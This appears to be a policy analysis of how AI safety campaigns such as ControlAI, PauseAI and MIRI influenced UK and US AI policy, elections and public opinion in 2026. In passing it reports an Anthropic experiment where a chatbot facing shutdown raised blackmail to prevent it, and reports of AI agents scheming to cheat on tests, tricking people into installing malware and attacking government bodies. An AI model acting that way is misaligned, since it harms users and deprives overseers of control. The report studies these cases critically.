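The G20 commitment is the closest match to what the campaign asked for, and the dates fit. Sobel asked for AI safety to be part of the presidency in an article for PoliticsHome, and the 70 lawmakers made the same request in their letter of 11 September. Burnham then told the Labour Party conference, within about a month of the letter, that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20. But the match is weak evidence of the campaign's influence, because anyone who wanted Britain to start international talks on AI would have noticed that it was about to chair the G20.

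### What else could explain the prime minister's warning

The AI Security Institute is the most likely influence on what Burnham said. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute told Burnham that AI systems could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he repeated this to MPs. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. The letter also used that term. ControlAI's draft bill also targets automated AI research, but Burnham's wording is much closer to the letter's.

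However, the institute's advice wasn't enough by itself to change the government's position. In the January debate, Hunt quoted a December 2025 report in which the institute warned of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and ministers responded by talking about regulation at the point of use. By November, the institute could also point to evidence that companies were using AI to speed up their own research. Burnham had promised to focus on AI at the G20 weeks before he asked the institute to publish its letter, so the letter can't have caused that decision, though earlier private advice might have.

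AI incidents explain the timing better. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 July a minister was still telling the Lords about a bill to make regulation better for growth. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack at the end of July. By early October Breese could cite reports that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The government's tone changed over the same period. In November Burnham said that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions.

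But ControlAI was also most active in Parliament at that time. Sobel introduced his bill the day Coxon resigned. The 70 lawmakers published their letter three days later, while millions of people were reading Coxon's warning. Nobody can separate these effects from the dates.

Burnham's arrival as prime minister may also have mattered. That autumn he attended his first party conference as Labour leader. New prime ministers look for causes of their own, and AI safety was an obvious choice for British diplomacy. Britain had hosted an international AI safety summit in 2023, and Leong had already told peers in January that it led discussions on AI at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations. Burnham might have chosen AI as the theme of Britain's G20 year even if he had never heard of ControlAI.

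Others were also asking for new rules. In June Lord Holmes called for an AI bill covering every sector, partly in the interests of citizens, creative workers and investors (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026)). The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reports that Parliament's human rights committee demanded a comprehensive bill in September. Baroness Harding had suggested in January that Britain copy the Warnock committee, which settled the ethics of embryo research in the 1980s before the science had caught up. Within three weeks Hunt, Tarassenko and Clement-Jones had all praised the idea. The government has not introduced a general AI bill, and the November announcement did not include a commission like Warnock's, so by the same standard these advocates have had no more success than ControlAI.

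The companies also had direct access to Burnham. Two days before the announcement, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The guardrail on independent experts resembles Amodei's September offer to let outside evaluators into Anthropic.

ControlAI was probably not the main cause of the government's new position, because ministers did not adopt the distinctive parts of its programme, such as the shutdown powers. They chose transparency, incident reports and outside checks, which have many supporters. ControlAI may still have helped make loss of control a normal subject for a prime minister to raise. It had briefed the prime minister's office and well over a hundred lawmakers, so Burnham and his advisers were more likely to have heard the argument before the incidents made it urgent.

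ControlAI very probably caused a detailed ban to reach Parliament in 2026. It may have made Burnham somewhat more likely to take AI to the G20. There is little sign that it shaped the guardrails themselves. A researcher could test this judgement by requesting the briefings that officials wrote before the conference speech, or by interviewing the speech's drafters, to see whether the lawmakers' letter comes up.

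A campaign's position can still fail after it is adopted. Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. The United States is a G20 member, and Trump had already dismissed the idea in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Neville-Jones had predicted that kind of obstacle in January.

### State laws in the United States

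American states have gone further than Britain, because three of them have passed laws on frontier AI. On 3 September 2026 the laws' main sponsors in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to agree at once on a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not name any campaign, and justified the call with reports of AI agents "hacking companies in the real world", scheming to cheat on tests and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

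This is good evidence that the incidents prompted the statement, but poor evidence about the laws, because the sponsors were explaining a new request to companies and California had passed its law in 2025, well before the incidents. The sponsors also want initiatives to "pace the frontier of AI development", which resembles *Pacing the Frontier*, the title of the letter that AI company employees had published five weeks earlier. This suggests that the employees influenced the sponsors' language more than ControlAI or MIRI did.

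The history of California's law contains clearer evidence of a campaign's involvement, because outside groups can formally sponsor bills there. Sponsorship shows involvement more reliably than thanks in a speech. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The campaign for SB 1047 may have made this law look like a reasonable compromise.

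Utah's HB 286, the transparency bill that the White House opposed, did not get as far. A fair count of what campaigns achieve has to include bills like this one as well as the laws that passed.

### Federal bills

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, and none was law. Transformer, which covers AI policy, reported that month that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

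- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

ControlAI was already briefing congressional offices by the spring, so it could have influenced these proposals. But none of them is the worldwide ban on superintelligence that it wants. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators and limits on growth are closer to what Amodei proposed in November. That resemblance doesn't prove he inspired them either, since researchers and officials had discussed outside evaluation for years.

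A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders may be a closer match. Pinsent Masons, citing TIME, reported in September that he would probably introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and that ControlAI was working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's. Pinsent Masons did not report that ControlAI helped Sanders. It considered the bill unlikely to succeed because the Republican majority in Congress and the Trump administration favour faster AI development.

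ControlAI could run a randomized experiment on Congress, which is impossible with a single prime minister. The House of Representatives has 435 members, so ControlAI could choose at random which half of the offices to approach first. A few months later, it could count how many members in each half had co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, keeping those who had refused a meeting in the count for their half. If 20% of the first half had co-sponsored it and only 10% of the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Members talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to the second half, and the difference would understate the campaign's influence. The experiment would measure support for a bill rather than the passage of a law, but ControlAI would learn much more about its influence this way than from another list of signatures.

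## How campaigns can backfire

A campaign backfires when it leaves its own cause worse off, for instance by making people less willing to believe the next warning. Earlier sections examined two such accusations, that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms and that campaigners enlist worried parents for a different cause. Other risks come from what campaigns put in their titles, whom they provoke and who funds them.

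### Sensational titles

Drew Spartz made a video for his YouTube channel, Species, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot that faced being switched off raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he based the new word on a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper.

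Spartz didn't make the murder up, but the title presents a minor detail as the main finding. Someone who sees the word "murder" in the title and doesn't watch the video could easily conclude that an AI has killed somebody, or tried to, outside a test.

YouTube tends to spread videos that people click on, so creators keep changing their titles until more people click. That process doesn't reward accuracy. ControlAI has paid for videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Spartz has since turned to stories about how AI might take over the world, because he thinks they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

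In defence of the less accurate title, the more accurate one failed, and 10 million people had a chance to hear the video explain what really happened. But viewers of the two AI in Context videos watched only about a third of them on average, so an explanation late in a video misses much of the audience. Any explanation in the video also misses everyone who saw the title and didn't click.

Spartz could hardly defend replacing blackmail with murder as a matter of style, because it changes the substance. Hou and colleagues concluded from their experiment that a text's substance probably affects readers more than whether it describes AI in human terms. They also found that people who had read the "Doomsday" packet described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. The evidence for this looks weak, although they call it strong. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect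 and no effect, was 2.7, and elsewhere in the paper they call a slightly higher one weak.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the "murder" title reduced viewers' trust. The risk is greatest for campaigns like ControlAI's, which ask people to believe experts, because an opponent can discredit them just by showing the title next to the paper. A campaign can cheaply test a title before publishing by showing it and the thumbnail to 50 strangers, asking what the AI did and whether anyone got hurt, and comparing their answers with the paper. If many think somebody died, the title is misleading, even if the video is accurate.

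### Do warnings advertise AI?

Some critics think that warnings of doom help AI companies by making their products sound very powerful. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, jokes that "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he answers that a risk can be real and still help to sell shares in the companies, whether or not the people who give the warnings intend it.

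The argument is most plausible for investors, who want to own whatever turns out to be the most powerful technology in history. It is weaker for ordinary customers, because companies would presumably use fear in their advertising more often if it sold chatbots. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment".

*New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial that Anthropic showed in July 2026 during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. It opens with a burning house. A voice asks, "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. Another asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions", and Anthropic said that addressing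 such questions was its job.

The commercial only partly fits Serazio's description. It uses the headstones to build trust in Anthropic as the company that takes the danger seriously, rather than to show how capable its models are. This may be worse for ControlAI or MIRI, because a viewer who has learned from a campaign to fear superintelligence could conclude from the commercial that responsible people already have it under control and that governments needn't do anything.

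It is unknown whether viewers drew that conclusion. People online quickly mocked the commercial, and Sam Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire". But people who post about an advertisement are a poor sample of those who saw it, and Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor.

The best evidence against the advertising argument comes from the same "Doomsday" readers, whose view of AI's effect on society worsened. They didn't say whether they would use AI more or buy shares, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. A campaign could easily add those questions to its own tests, and also ask which company people trust most. If a video raises both concern about AI and trust in Anthropic, it is partly an advertisement for Anthropic.

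Campaigns also suffer when people merely suspect a sales pitch. Lawmakers tell ControlAI's advisers that chief executives exaggerate to attract investors, and executives' warnings didn't persuade the conservatives in the July dial tests. A campaign can avoid the problem by relying more on incidents and on people who gave up money to speak.

### Super PACs and the "doomer" label

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that opposes strict regulation of AI. Its stated mission is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" or let China pull ahead (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). It launched in August 2025 and wants a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president,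 Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the largest donors. By August 2026, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) was calling it a $140 million network.

Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In June, Public First's nonprofit arm said it had raised $80 million in all (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

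AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The table combines results from Stan with those in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First and other groups that favour regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
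| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in his primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
| Alabama's 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

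Leading the Future targeted Bores because he had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. Fortune (2026) puts the spending on his side at $19 million, including money from other super PACs that favour AI safety. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a friendlier member of Congress. Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Public First had spent more on this race than on any other in the table, and its candidate lost to someone who could now present himself as independent of Anthropic.

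Brad Carson of Public First thought the fight had been worthwhile because it "raised AI safety as a salient issue". In the same article, on Encode AI's website, Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Carson could test his claim by asking voters in that district and a similar one nearby to name their top issues.

The November results are weak evidence about either network's influence. Most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost, in a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and South Carolina. Overall win rates are even weaker evidence. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which AI companies modelled their own, could claim a success rate of about 92% because it mostly backed favourites. Its candidates won all 74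 races in which they were favoured, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Leading the Future also mostly avoided close races after the primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and linked this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

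The networks could also be affecting policy in ways that election results don't show, even when their candidates lose. A state legislator who has watched a network spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and nobody would record that decision.

The campaigns probably did not cause most of this opposition. Leading the Future copied a model that had worked for cryptocurrency, and it opposed Bores because of a law he had sponsored. Companies facing expensive rules would have organised against those rules even without public warnings about extinction. But the campaigns gave their opponents a useful target. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call the AI safety community "doomers" who impede American progress. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers'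 negative views of AI. Opponents can now apply the same label to anyone who wants stricter testing of chatbots as to someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability in AI. She says funding for both camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, as the Trump administration does. In her view, this undermines policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

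Some advertisers also try to make regulation a partisan issue. White reports that in Kansas the Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". In March, a "pro-family" coalition with the same name had presented itself as an opponent of Big Tech. If they are the same group, a campaign's conservative allies on child safety can also lead conservative voters to see AI regulation as a left-wing project.

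Voters are much less sharply divided than the lobbyists. In AP-NORC's September poll, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly, though the share was 22 points higher among Democrats. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute points out that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders endorsed the same declaration. If the gap between the parties grows each time pollsters repeat the question, the issue is becoming partisan, and a campaign that tracks the gap would see this well before it lost a vote in Congress. The campaign could also check whether its own messages widen the gap by reporting its test results separately for each party.

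### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the metal gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

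These are still allegations. In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

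The evidence about his motive comes mostly from things he is said to have written:

- Court documents say he wrote about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", as Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report.
- An account in his name on Substack, a newsletter site, had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- In early December he wrote on PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat platform, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", according to The Decoder (2026). A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

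If the suspect carried out the attack and wrote these things, fear of extinction was probably part of his motive, but that doesn't show that a campaign caused the attack. People look for books and forums that match what they already believe, and a frightened person could have heard the same warning from AI executives, including Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. No one knows what part the suspect's mental health played, or what he would have done if he had never heard of PauseAI or MIRI.

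After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was attacked, industry figures including Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Lehane's anger is understandable, but OpenAI would also benefit if its critics became quieter. Altman posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker.

PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, both condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*). According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), PauseAI said he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but PauseAI had flagged one as "ambiguous". It removed him from the server after the attack. Disclosing the messages probably served PauseAI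 better than a bare denial would have, since journalists were already finding them.

Apart from this case, there is a serious argument that rhetoric can lead to violence. Someone who becomes convinced that a few companies will soon kill everyone may decide that petitions are too slow. Large audiences also make rare reactions more likely. If one in a million viewers responded with violence, a rate invented for illustration, a video with 10 million viewers would produce ten attackers. Campaigners can reply that people who believe a danger is real can't reasonably keep quiet about it, and that a firebomb discredits the cause without stopping a company. Both replies are fair, but they support wording the message carefully rather than ignoring the risk.

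PauseAI's moderator noticed the December message four months before the attack. Its wording, "it's time to actually act," could just as well have come from someone urging people to join a march, though it looks ominous now. Moderators can't identify a future attacker from one sentence, but they can decide in advance who reads flagged messages, when to speak to the writer privately and when to call the police. Banning someone removes the message but also stops moderators from seeing what that person writes next.

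Campaigns can also end a frightening message with something specific and lawful to do. No study shows that this prevents violence. But viewers of *The Day After* felt less able to prevent a nuclear war after watching it, and a campaign could ask its own viewers whether they feel the same way about AI.

### Who pays for the warnings

Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn has also backed ControlAI, and Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, funds AI safety work. Critics draw opposite conclusions from such ties. Industry super PACs say the movement promotes regulation that would favour Anthropic over its competitors. Williams argues that effective altruism has become too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and wants humanists to lead instead.

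Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, rejects the idea that safety advocates are sounding the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too cozy with these companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would badly hurt them.

Each group's demands provide some evidence about whether it serves Anthropic's interests. An investor in Anthropic could profit from safety rules that Anthropic already follows and its competitors don't, but would lose a great deal if governments banned superintelligence. ControlAI wants such a ban, so Tallinn's investment hasn't kept it from demanding something that would hurt Anthropic. MIRI wants an even broader halt. The suspicion fits Public First better, because Anthropic pays it directly and it asks for safeguards, not a halt. Anthropic says that governing AI well requires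 more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Sledge reports that Anthropic also stipulated that its money for Public First's nonprofit can't go towards elections. But receiving millions for its other work lets the nonprofit spend more of its remaining money on elections, so the condition doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

Kokotajlo's worry is harder to check, because a proposal that nobody makes leaves no record. A campaign's board could have staff keep a record whenever they drop a demand, noting why they dropped it and which funders would have lost money if it had succeeded. If the dropped demands are repeatedly the ones that would have cost a donor most, the board can spot the problem before critics do.

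Some critics consider the campaigns too hostile to the companies, which is roughly what a super PAC means by "doomer". A campaign can't satisfy both sets of critics by becoming more moderate, because Williams would see that as further evidence that it is close to the companies. It can disclose its funders and their investments, so that people can at least argue about the facts.

Paid videos raise a similar problem, because viewers trust a creator to choose subjects freely. Hank Green, whose *SciShow* made a paid episode with ControlAI, says he wants to expose his viewers to a variety of views. He points to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with Senator Sanders, a co-author of MIRI's book, and critics of AI hype. Green still doubts that AI would kill everyone, so ControlAI's payment evidently did not determine his opinion.

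A creator can announce that kind of sponsorship in the video itself, but grants and fellowships are easier for viewers to miss. The Frame Fellowship's quota for videos about AI applied to its fellows' output as a whole, so the sponsorship wasn't tied to any one video. The Future of Life Institute's grants to creators raise the same difficulty. If an opponent reveals such an arrangement, viewers may feel deceived even if every statement in the videos was true, and they may start to doubt creators who never took any money.

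Campaigns could avoid this by asking creators to name the funder in every video on the subject for as long as the support lasts. A campaign that fears the label will put viewers off can test this by showing the same video to two randomly chosen groups, telling only one of them who paid for it, and comparing how much each group trusts it. If the label greatly reduces trust, the campaign should find that out from its own test before an opponent publicizes the funding.
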